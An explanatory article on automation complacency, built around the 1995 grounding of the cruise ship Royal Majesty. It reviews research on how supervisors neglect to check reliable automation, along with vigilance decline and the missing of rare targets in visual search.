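# Automation complacency: why people check reliable automated systems less, and whether human-like AI makes it worse

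## Supervising automation that almost always works

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its real risk of failure warrants. It tends to grow while the system works well, and it does harm on the rare occasions when the system fails and the person in charge misses the fault or catches it late. Researchers have studied the problem in aircraft cockpits, industrial control rooms and ships' bridges. It now also concerns people who review the work of language models, the AI systems that produce text and computer code. In each setting, a machine does the task and a person, the supervisor, watches, checks or approves its work. The supervisor's job is usually easy, but a shipping accident in 1995 shows in unusual detail how it can go wrong.

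### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The following night, in clear weather and calm seas, it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. Its officers thought it was in the shipping lane, some 17 miles further east. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) questioned the officers and tested the equipment, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a cable.

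Within an hour of departure, the cable between the Royal Majesty's GPS antenna and receiver had pulled away from its connector far enough to cut off the satellite signal. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This kind of dead reckoning doesn't account for wind or current pushing the ship sideways. For about 34 hours, wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship towards the Nantucket shoals.

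The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in all, and it showed the letters SOL and DR (no valid satellite solution; dead reckoning) in small characters on a screen about three inches high. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, and the installer had never connected its external alarm. The autopilot, made by a different manufacturer, kept receiving positions, now flagged as invalid. Its designers had not programmed it to read that flag, so the console map still showed the ship moving along its planned track.

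Another alarm should have caught the error. The autopilot compared its own dead-reckoned position with the position from the GPS receiver and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, the two positions were practically identical and drifted away from the truth together, so the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

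The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, but they used coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to match the console. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which finds position from radio stations on land, and the investigators found no sign that it was malfunctioning. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. That testimony is hard to reconcile with what happened at about 7.20 p.m., when the ship passed a buoy that he took for the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but which was probably another buoy some 15 miles from it. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

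The second officer had the watch after eight o'clock. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights that a ship in the traffic lanes would not normally see. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He did not see the next buoy, but when the master telephoned to ask about it, he said he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the ship grounded at 10.25 p.m. A depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes earlier, but it was set to zero, the setting the crew used in harbour to keep it from sounding constantly.

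### What the supervisor is there to do

A supervisor watches what the system is doing, compares it with independent evidence, and intervenes when the two disagree. The crew of the Royal Majesty watched the system to some extent, but they had stopped comparing it with independent evidence, so nothing prompted them to intervene.

A check needs to be independent because it is useful only if its result could change when the system is wrong. The hourly plot reused the coordinates it was meant to test. The position alarm was no better, at least for this fault, because both of its inputs relied on the same compass and speed log. Both checks looked diligent, but they would have matched the autopilot's position wherever the wind took the ship. Loran-C, the depth of the water, a buoy identified by eye and the lights on Nantucket could all have revealed the error, but the officers neglected them.

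The NTSB suggested that experienced seamen neglected them partly because the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers may have come to think the old practice of using two independent sources was unnecessary. This is a belief about reliability, the share of occasions on which a system does its task correctly. A system fails when it produces a wrong output, or none when it should have produced one. The supervisor's own mistakes are counted separately.

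A system's reliability is an average, so it can't be used to tell which use will fail. A system that works 99.9% of the time will fail on average once in 1,000 uses. If the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The uses are often not independent, either, because a broken cable stays broken from one use to the next. As rough arithmetic, 34 bad hours in three and a half years (about 30,000 hours) also gives a reliability of around 99.9%, leaving aside shorter disturbances and time in port. Yet after the first hour or so of that voyage, no satellite position was available. An officer who took comfort from the long record at 10 p.m. on 10 June was relying on three and a half years when the cable was attached.

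The average also stops applying once there is evidence about the present case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer begins his watch with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the position display is badly wrong. An expected buoy does not appear. If officers on the right course miss that buoy one time in 50, and officers far off course always miss it, the odds of a fault rise fiftyfold, to about 1 in 20. Lookouts then report red lights that should not be visible from the lane, and these too are 50 times more likely if the ship is off course. If the two signs are independent, the odds become about 5 to 2 in favour of a fault, a probability of roughly 70%. The 99.9% figure was a good estimate when the ship left Bermuda, but it was of little use for judging the ship's position once lookouts were reporting the wrong lights.

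### Omissions, commissions, silence and false alarms

In *Automation*, a report to the US space agency NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka defined two kinds of error that people make when working with automated aids. An omission error happens when the aid fails to detect a problem and the person therefore doesn't notice it, as when a writer sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because her spelling checker didn't mark it. A commission error happens when the person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the aid without verifying it, or despite other evidence, as when a driver follows his satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. Skitka and her colleagues call the tendency to let an automated output stand in for other evidence "automation bias".

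The Royal Majesty's officers made both kinds of error. For most of the voyage they did nothing because no alarm sounded, which is an error of omission. On the last evening the second officer steered by the map even though his lookouts' reports didn't match it. This is closer to an error of commission, although he was following a symbol on a screen rather than an explicit instruction.

A silent failure gives no outward sign. For example, a backup program might report success every night while copying an empty folder, and its owner won't find out until they need the backup. A false alarm is a warning when there is no problem, such as a smoke detector going off because of burnt toast. Designers usually have to accept more of one to get less of the other, because an alarm sensitive enough to catch every fault will also go off when there is none.

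The NTSB described the ship's fault as a "silent" failure mode. There was a one-second chirp and some small lettering, but no warning at the console, where it mattered. The crew's earlier experience of GPS trouble made this worse. When something briefly blocked or disturbed the satellite signal, the radar map jumped about and the position alarm usually went off, and everything returned to normal within minutes. So the officers had a clear idea of what a GPS failure looked like, and this one looked different. The same episodes had also put SOL and DR on the receiver's screen many times without consequence. These were not false alarms, since the signal really had dropped out, but the investigators thought the officers had perhaps learned from them to pay the letters little attention.

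### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the general argument before the accident, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her argument has three steps and is mainly about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Automation takes over the routine work. Designers often regard human operators as unreliable and want them out of the system, but can only remove them from the tasks that designers know how to automate.

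Second, the operator is left with the tasks that were too hard or too unusual to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

The third step is that people are bad at monitoring and out of practice at taking over. Nobody can pay effective attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens, so in practice an alarm does the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm isn't working. Making operators keep a log is the classic way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty, twelve years later, fit that description well.

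Operators who rarely control a plant manually lose the skill to do so, and they become less able to recall how the plant behaves. An operator in continuous control also keeps a mental picture of the plant's current state, which takes time to build. In some plants, manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Operators who have only been monitoring lack that picture when an alarm requires them to take over. They also have to take over when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than ordinary operation required, despite having had less practice. Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

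On the Royal Majesty, monitoring failed just as the argument predicts, but lost skill is a weaker explanation. The master and the chief officer had each spent more than 20 years at sea, mostly on ships without an integrated bridge. When the master finally reached the bridge and switched a radar to its 12-mile range, he saw Nantucket at once. The officers still had the old skills, but those on watch had stopped using them. They lacked practice with this equipment when it malfunctioned. The second officer's preparation was three weeks of on-the-job training under routine conditions, with no test at the end.

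Checking a result can be far easier than producing it when there is evidence the machine did not supply. A navigator can catch a wrong satellite position by looking for a buoy, without repeating the calculation. Bainbridge asked by what standard a person is supposed to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than a person, and she called this "an impossible task". That seems too strong as a general claim, but her objection fully applies where there is no independent evidence, or where getting it takes as much work as doing the task by hand.

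Bainbridge and the NTSB both attributed part of the trouble to causes other than the supervisor. Bainbridge counted designers' errors among the major sources of trouble and held that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with the officers' overreliance on the automation, but it also lists the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he had seen. The investigators thought the ship probably would not have grounded if the equipment and its human operators had been better integrated. The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual of the possibility that "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and proposed automating the supervision too as the next stage of development. This would help when a navigator loses interest,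 but someone would then have to monitor the supervising system as well.

### Three ways to miss a failure

A supervisor can miss a problem in three ways. He may not look, as when the second officer did not consult the Loran-C receiver, which he regarded as a backup for when the GPS broke down. He may look without noticing, as the officers did when they copied coordinates from a screen that also showed SOL and DR. Or he may notice something but be unable to judge what it means, like a plant operator who sees an odd reading and cannot tell whether the sensor or the process is failing. A reminder to check may get an operator to look, but may not help one who does not know what the reading should be. Some cases fit more than one category. The second officer knew he had not seen the buoy, and he could have used a chart, a second radar or a telephone to the master to find out why, but he supposed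 that the radar might not have picked it up.

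## Complacency: checking an automated system too little

The officers of the Royal Majesty had a second position receiver on board and did not compare it with the first. Most people would call that complacent, which implies that the officers should have checked more often. Researchers used the word for years without saying how much checking would be enough.

### Defining complacency

In an early definition from 1976, analysts who coded incident reports for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System described complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. The reports were confidential and came from American flight crews and air traffic controllers. In 1981, Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation, called complacency a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion".

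Both definitions treat complacency as the supervisor's state of mind, which an investigator can't observe. In practice, people infer it after an accident. They take the missed fault as evidence that the crew was too satisfied, then use that satisfaction to explain why the crew missed it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and used a definition that does not refer to the person's state of mind. Complacency occurs when a person is monitoring an automated system, does so less often than some standard or optimal rate, and the performance of the whole system visibly suffers, usually because the person misses a failure or reacts to it very late. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that definitions vary but generally agree on these points.

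The second part matters most and is the hardest to apply, because it requires a standard rate of checking. That rate depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure does, and what else the supervisor could be doing with the time. Few experimenters have worked out such a rate, which is why the engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that people called complacent may be checking about as often as they should.

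Another problem is that the third part makes complacency depend on whether a fault occurs. Suppose two night-shift operators each glance at an automated process once an hour, and a fault develops on only one shift. By the three-part definition, only the operator on that shift was complacent, although both behaved identically. Merritt and colleagues report the complaint that this definition is circular because it includes the outcome that complacency is supposed to produce. It makes more sense to define complacency as checking too little, and to treat a missed failure as the way it is usually discovered.

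Parasuraman and Riley had earlier used a broader term, "misuse", for any overreliance on automation. Misuse includes failures of monitoring, which is what complacency refers to, and biased decisions, such as following a machine's bad advice.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and his colleagues rejected the idea of complacency, calling it a "folk model", an everyday notion presented as science. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. They also argued that nobody can falsify it, because any missed failure counts as an instance, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant to describe.

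Parasuraman and others replied that if researchers define complacency by what people check and what they miss, experiments can contradict predictions about it. Some experiments have done so. The reply seems right about the laboratory, where the experimenter knows when the system failed and can compare people who had different experiences of it. Dekker's charge still applies to many accident reports. Saying that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent adds nothing without separate evidence of how often the crew had been checking and how often it should have been.

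### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) made complacency measurable. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions, doing three tasks at once. They manually kept a marker on a moving target and managed the aircraft's fuel. They also watched the engine systems for malfunctions, which an automated routine was responsible for detecting.

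The routine detected only some of the malfunctions, and its reliability was the percentage it detected. When it missed one, the participant received no alert and was supposed to notice the fault on the gauges and deal with it.

For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant at either about 88% or about 56%. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose routine had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied.

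A rough calculation shows how much that gap matters. The varying systems had an average reliability of about 72%, as did the two kinds of constant system taken together. Out of 100 malfunctions, the automated routine would catch about 72 and leave 28 for the person. At a 33% detection rate, the person catches about 9 of the 28, so together they catch 81. At 82%, the person catches about 23, for a total of 95. Because the systems were equally reliable on average, the difference comes from how well people used the information on the screen.

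The gap took about 20 minutes of automated operation to appear, which is roughly what one would expect if experience of the system caused it. During the first ten minutes, the varying groups had not yet seen the reliability change, so they had no more reason to be wary than anyone else.

In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the system. They caught nearly all the failures, and whether the reliability varied no longer mattered. So the gauges were legible and the faults noticeable. People missed the faults when they had other work to do and the automated system had behaved the same way for a while.

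The design was based on what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms an attitude to something new in the setting where they first meet it. If they keep meeting it in the same way, the attitude becomes fixed and they stop asking whether it still fits. Parasuraman and his colleagues reasoned that a system with steady reliability would encourage this commitment, while one whose reliability kept changing would prevent it.

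The results fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one. Participants with a varying system met a burst of failures every other ten minutes, and may have kept checking because these had recently caught them off guard. Either way, the level of reliability alone doesn't explain the result. The constant groups that performed poorly included people whose system missed more than four malfunctions in ten, which gave them no reason to be complacent. In another experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people did catch more failures when a system was less reliable, but they still did worse than people who did the detecting by hand.

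These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because a system that misses one malfunction in eight is bad by the standards of real equipment. At 99.9% reliability, a participant would have to sit through a thousand malfunctions, on average, to see one that the automation missed, and no laboratory can keep volunteers that long.

### Failures that happen once

In a 1996 study, Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once per session, which was closer to real conditions. People who also had manual tasks were more likely to miss the failure than people who only had to monitor. More people also missed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early, though the strain of monitoring for a long time may explain this as much as complacency does.

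The effect of having other work to do helps explain an earlier result that had seemed to contradict the idea of complacency. In 1989, Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic controller's job with or without an automated aid that warned of aircraft on course to collide. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. If long experience of a working aid makes people careless, the participants should have handled the late failure badly. They did not, and the experiment gave no reliable sign of complacency. But they had only one task, and Parasuraman and his colleagues later found almost perfect detection under that condition. One failure in each of two working periods is also too little data to support much of a conclusion either way.

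In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues put 20 people in a simulator of an automated highway, where the car controlled its own speed and its distance from the car in front. The researchers then staged a malfunction in which drivers had to take over speed control to avoid ending up almost touching the vehicle ahead. Only half of them did. These drivers had no fuel to manage and no target to track, so competition from manual work can't be the full explanation. But a driver who didn't brake may have seen the problem and assumed the car would correct it, which would be too much trust in the system rather than a lapse of monitoring.

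More recent driving research has also produced mixed findings, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025). Their paper, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to pool studies of cars that steer and keep their distance under a driver's supervision. Some earlier studies reported a marked increase in glances away from the road when the system was on, while others did not.

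Experiments have found complacency in pilots and air traffic controllers. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that it occurs in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

That second conclusion sounds odd because practice improves most things, but practice with a system that works also gives a supervisor less reason to check it. Another ten hours make the manual tasks easier, which should free some attention for monitoring. However, each uneventful hour is further evidence that monitoring is a waste of time. If anything, this kind of practice strengthens the habit of not checking, unlike practice in which the system sometimes fails.

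### Where the attention goes

The most widely accepted explanation is that supervisors with several tasks shift their attention towards the ones they are performing by hand. Merritt and colleagues consider this shift the core of the current understanding of complacency. It needn't involve laziness. A pilot who neglects a manual task finds out within seconds, because the aircraft drifts off its heading, but neglecting an automated task has no effect until the automation fails.

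Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who has spent much of his career on aviation displays, uses a small formula to predict where operators look. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk given to NASA, presents it in this form:

P(scan) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly a display catches the eye. Effort is the work of moving the gaze to it, which increases with distance. Expectancy is how often the operator expects something to happen there, and value is the importance of the task the display supports.

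In an invented example of the formula, a manual tracking display has a salience of 1, an effort of 0, an expectancy of 4 and a value of 2, for a total of 7. A set of engine gauges has a salience of 1, an effort of 1, an expectancy of 3 and a value of 3, for a total of 6. If the operator divides looks in proportion to the totals, the gauges get 6 out of 13, or 46%. The automation then runs without a fault until the operator expects almost nothing from the gauges, and their expectancy drops to 0.5. Their total falls to 3.5, and they get a third of the looks. The operator still rates the engines as more important than the tracking task, and looks at the gauges less only because an event there seems less likely.

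Eye-tracking studies support at least the direction of this prediction. Merritt and colleagues describe one in which operators who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process than operators who caught the errors. Other researchers found similar results.

Complacency depends on more than where people look. At least two groups of researchers tried to fix it by putting the automated task directly in front of people. In one study, they superimposed the engine gauges on the tracking display. Participants following the target were then looking straight at the gauges as well, but they still missed the failures.

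This seriously limits what eye-tracking can show, because a person can look at a gauge without checking it. The officers who copied satellite coordinates onto a chart every hour, from a small screen that also displayed a warning, were in much the same position as the participants with the superimposed gauges. They ran short of attention, and a person can be attending to the target even when the gauge is in the middle of their visual field.

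The explanation that people attend to manual tasks at the expense of automated ones is still fairly loose. It comes close to restating the result, which was Dekker's first complaint. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* makes the point more mildly, saying that researchers know a good deal about the circumstances in which complacency occurs but lack a strong psychological theory of it. The article offers a computational model to help fill that gap. Wickens's formula is a step in the same direction, since it makes numerical predictions that eye-tracking data can show to be wrong.

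### Can a questionnaire find complacent people?

Some people in these experiments catch most of the failures and others catch hardly any, so an employer might hope to identify complacent supervisors in advance. In 1993 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire for this, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale. Respondents rate how much they agree with 16 statements about automation, chosen from an initial 100. One statement is that they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

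Merritt and colleagues reviewed this scale after 25 years. Some of its items refer to technologies hardly anyone still uses, such as video recorders and library card catalogues. The original analysis sorted the items into four groups (confidence, reliance, trust and safety) using data from 139 respondents, a small sample for that kind of analysis. Later researchers often ignored the groups and added up the scores for all the items. The published article printed only 12 of the 16 items, and Merritt and colleagues could not obtain the other four.

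They object mainly to what the scale measures. Most of its items are about whether the respondent thinks well of automation, and few are about checking it. A person can believe that cash machines are safer than tellers and still monitor automated systems carefully.

So they wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation when there is too much to do. They recruited 500 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and kept 475 after removing careless or extreme responses. The items fell into two groups, one about using automation to lighten the workload and the other about monitoring the automation. Respondents also read about hypothetical situations and said how often they would check the automated system in each. Only the monitoring items predicted those answers. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.42, which means they accounted for about 18% of the variation between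 people.

That is a respectable figure for a questionnaire, but it relates what people said about monitoring to what they said, in the same sitting, they would do. No participant actually monitored a system. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that eye-tracking or similar measures of real behaviour would be stronger evidence. Until someone collects that evidence, employers would be unwise to use such a score to choose supervisors.

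How much supervisors say they trust a system is not a much better guide to whether they are checking it. Researchers who measured both have found a weak link, although Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which higher trust went with less effective monitoring. The attention account suggests why the link is weak. An operator who distrusts a system may still neglect it when other tasks are urgent, and one who trusts it completely may monitor it because there is nothing else to do.

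### The first failure

Wickens argues that supervisors respond particularly badly the first time a system fails, because the failure is totally unexpected. If this first-failure effect is real, it matters a great deal in practice, since a very reliable system may fail only once in a supervisor's career.

He supports the claim with experiments that Fitri Trapsilawati ran in Singapore. The 48 participants, who all had experience of air traffic control, directed simulated traffic with an aid that recommended a manoeuvre whenever two aircraft were on course to come too close. For several blocks of trials, every recommendation was sound. Then the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent the aircraft into conflict with a third. The participants resolved noticeably fewer conflicts on that trial than when the aid was right.

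Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. The standard radar picture shows traffic from above, so controllers without the extra display had no easy way to see that a climb would lead into other traffic. When the aid failed, performance dropped much less among the controllers who had the extra display. Some of the other group's apparent complacency may therefore have been a lack of the information they needed to check the aid's advice about altitude.

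Results are mixed on whether people handle an automated system's first failure worse than later ones. Thackray and Touchstone found that participants responded more slowly to the first failure than to the second, but found no other evidence of complacency. Other researchers have looked for a first-failure effect and not found one.

The question is hard to study because each participant can meet a first failure only once. If 24 people face one and half of them catch it, the standard error on that 50% is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 30% and 70%. Experiments with a single failure show that people do worse when the automation fails than when it works, but they can't settle the question because they have no second failure to compare with the first. When there is a second failure, participants meet it later in the session, when they are more practised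 and perhaps more tired.

### More automation, worse failures?

Automated systems vary in how reliable and consistent they are, and also in how much of the job they do, which researchers call the degree of automation. The degree rises as the machine moves from assessing the situation to deciding what to do about it, and as it leaves less for the person to do at either stage. Wickens uses a cockpit collision-avoidance aid as an example. At the lowest degree, the aid displays all the nearby traffic. At the next, it displays only the aircraft that is the greatest threat. At a higher degree, it offers a choice of actions, such as climbing or turning left, and at the highest, it tells the pilot to climb or does it for him.

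Wickens claims that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. He calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

An experiment with a simulated robotic arm, of the kind that astronauts operate, illustrates complacency. In one version, the operator steered the arm by hand towards given coordinates. In the second, the operator still steered, but an orange line on the screen showed the path. In the third, an autopilot followed the line. Participants practised for several hours and then completed six trials in which everything worked. More automation made them faster and more accurate.

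On the seventh trial the coordinates were wrong, so the orange line led into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed. Operators who steered along the line themselves did almost as well as those who had no automation. Operators with the autopilot did clearly worse, hitting the table or entering a forbidden zone more often. Those who steered presumably had to watch where the arm was going, which gave them a chance to see the table.

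Broader evidence comes from a meta-analysis that Wickens and three colleagues published in 2014, covering 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees of automation by how much the machine did, ranked the results by performance, and measured how closely the two rankings matched, from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (exactly the same). Routine performance tended to be better with more automation (an average of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but performance after the automation broke down tended to be worse (an average of −0.34 across nine). The pattern was stronger in the handful of studies where the automation crossed from analysing information to choosing an action.

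These numbers show the direction of the effect but not its size. Two conditions counted as different only if the original experimenters had found a statistically significant difference between them, so small and large effects got the same rank. Nine studies is also a small number, and some of them found no negative effect. The researchers who combined the studies later conceded that very few of the 18 had involved real operators doing complex work.

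Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack account in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, with licensed operating crews working through realistic procedures. A computerised system helped the crews carry out the procedures and did more of the work in some conditions than in others. The lumberjack account predicts that crews with more automation will find the work easier, be less aware of the situation, and handle failures worse. Instead, the crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and failure handling did not appear.

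Jamieson and Skraaning would not have been surprised by their result. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and are essentially unpredictable. If so, we may learn little about a control room from an experiment in which a student steers a simulated arm around a table.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, giving several reasons to doubt that the study had tested their claim. The most important is that the failure was in a plant valve, which did not close when it should have, while the computerised procedure system, whose degree of automation the experimenters were varying, kept working. There is little reason to expect a working aid to harm a crew that is dealing with a broken valve. A proper test would have the aid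 suggest a wrong step or stop working without notice.

This objection is strong, and so is the complaint that the study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off. The reply also questions the measure of awareness, which recorded whether operators knew which plant readings were important at a given moment. An operator could know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings also suggested that more automation did leave them further out of the loop.

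Wickens and colleagues suggest that eight crews in each ordering of the conditions may have been too few to reveal a difference in failure handling. That is a fair reason not to treat the missing effect as proof of no effect, but it doesn't turn the result into support for the lumberjack account. They conclude that whether the account applies to complex real-world work remains an open question.

The debate has since turned to what counts as an automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions in the field have been too narrow or too broad, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow ones. The Royal Majesty case shows why the boundary is hard to draw. The loose cable was a fault in the equipment that feeds the automation, and the receiver and autopilot then worked as designed, so on a strict view no automated component failed. But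 the officers still had a wrong position on their screen, and the distinction does little to help a supervisor decide whether to trust a position.

There is reasonable evidence that, for novices on fairly simple tasks, automating more of the work improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle, especially when the machine chooses the action. For experienced crews in complex settings, the claim is plausible but largely untested. An experiment could test it by varying how much of the work an aid does for licensed operators and having the aid be wrong on one occasion.

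## Vigilance decline and the missing of rare events

A supervisor can miss a failure because they have been watching for too long or because failures seldom occur. Long watching may explain why some people missed a late failure in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment. Researchers have found both effects in tasks with no automated system, so neither depends on what a person believes about a machine.

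### Watching for a long time

In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Mackworth devised a laboratory version of the job and published the results in 1948. For more than two hours, observers watched a clock hand that moved round in regular steps, and they had to report the occasional double step.

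Observers detected fewer of the double steps after the first half hour. This tendency to catch fewer rare signals the longer one watches is called vigilance decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the research, reports that Mackworth found the same thing when people listened for sounds. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* (2022) points out that even highly motivated people found it hard to complete the test without mistakes.

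Researchers still use versions of the clock test. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes one in which a white dot jumps round a circle every two seconds for about 33 minutes. The dot makes nearly 1,000 jumps, of which 32 are double. The observer has one second to press a button after a double jump, and an observer who wasn't paying attention at that moment cannot look again.

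### Looking for something rare

A radiologist can look at an X-ray again because it stays on the screen until they move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats this as an important difference between screening and the older vigilance tasks. But the targets in screening are very rare. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women who have a screening mammogram have breast cancer.

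Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, tested whether rarity alone makes people miss things. Twelve observers searched cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs for a tool, and each display stayed up until they answered. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one display in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They reported a tool that wasn't there only 0.03% of the time.

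Each observer saw 200 displays at each of the two higher rates but 2,000 at the lowest, because showing 20 tools at a rate of 1% takes 2,000 displays. Tiredness could therefore explain some of the 30%, but it can't easily explain the rise from 7% to 16%, since those two sets were equally long.

Observers also said "no" much faster when tools were rare. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each correct "no" encourages people to answer slightly faster the next time, until they give up in less time than they usually need to find a target.

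### Sensitivity and the criterion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to explain why someone misses a target. The theory assumes that every case, whether or not it contains a target, gives the observer some evidence, and that this evidence is noisy, so a harmless bag sometimes looks more suspicious than one with a knife in it. Two quantities then determine how often the observer is right.

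Sensitivity (d′) is the average difference between targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before saying "target". A stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms and more misses, even if sensitivity is unchanged.

A stricter criterion is easy to confuse with a gain in sensitivity. At a symposium in 1961, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent was explaining the theory when another participant mentioned observers who, with practice, made more correct detections and fewer false ones. The participant assumed Broadbent would say that their criterion had become more stringent, but he replied, "No, that is not so". A stricter observer reports less of everything, so correct detections would fall along with false ones. If correct detections rise while false alarms fall, the observer has become better at telling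 signals from noise, which is a gain in sensitivity.

The theory also gives the best criterion for a given situation. An observer who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should say "target" when the evidence is at least β times as likely to have come from a target as from a non-target, where

β = odds against a target × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose that d′ is 2 and that the evidence from non-targets and targets follows bell curves of equal width, with averages of 0 and 2. A target is then e^(2x − 2) times as likely as a non-target to produce evidence of strength x. The best criterion is the point where this ratio equals β, which is x = 1 + ½ ln β.

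| Share of cases that are targets | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | β | Best criterion | Targets caught | False alarms among non-targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | equal | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | equal | 99 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 times as high | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

When half the cases are targets, the best criterion lies midway between the two averages. When one case in a hundred is a target, the best criterion moves to 3.3, well above the average target, and the ideal observer misses nine targets in ten. This observer examines every case with full attention and never tires, so some misses of rare events result from where the criterion is set rather than from inattention.

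When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the strict criterion is best because it produces the fewest errors. In 10,000 cases with 100 targets, the strict observer misses 90 targets and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of about 95 errors. An observer who keeps the criterion at 1 misses only 16 targets but raises about 1,570 false alarms. Someone who says "no" to every case without looking makes 100 errors, so even the ideal observer does only slightly better than not looking.

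But a miss and a false alarm are seldom equally bad. If missing a tumour is 99 times as bad as recalling a healthy patient for another test, the criterion should go back to 1, and catching 84 tumours justifies 1,570 false alarms. An observer who keeps using the strict criterion is attentive but gives too little weight to misses.

Rarity matters less when sensitivity is higher. With a d′ of 4 and equal costs, the ideal observer's misses rise from about 2% to about 20% as targets go from one case in two to one in a hundred, which is close to the rise Wolfe and colleagues observed. This similarity doesn't prove that their observers behaved ideally, but a sensible observer would also miss many more targets when they are rare.

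### Strict, hasty or not looking

The 2005 experiment could not show whether observers had become stricter, because false alarms were already too close to zero to fall much further. In 2007 Wolfe and other colleagues used a harder task, searching X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When targets became rare, misses rose and false alarms fell, while sensitivity changed little. This is the pattern expected from a stricter criterion, and *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes it as the typical result.

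A simpler explanation is that people press the wrong key. Someone who has answered "no" a hundred times in a row may press "no" again just before seeing the tool. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their 20 observers a key for reversing their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a tool, observers without that key missed 31% of the tools. Those with the key missed 27% at first and 10% after their corrections. That was the same rate as when 10% of displays contained a tool. Misses accounted for 94% of the corrections.

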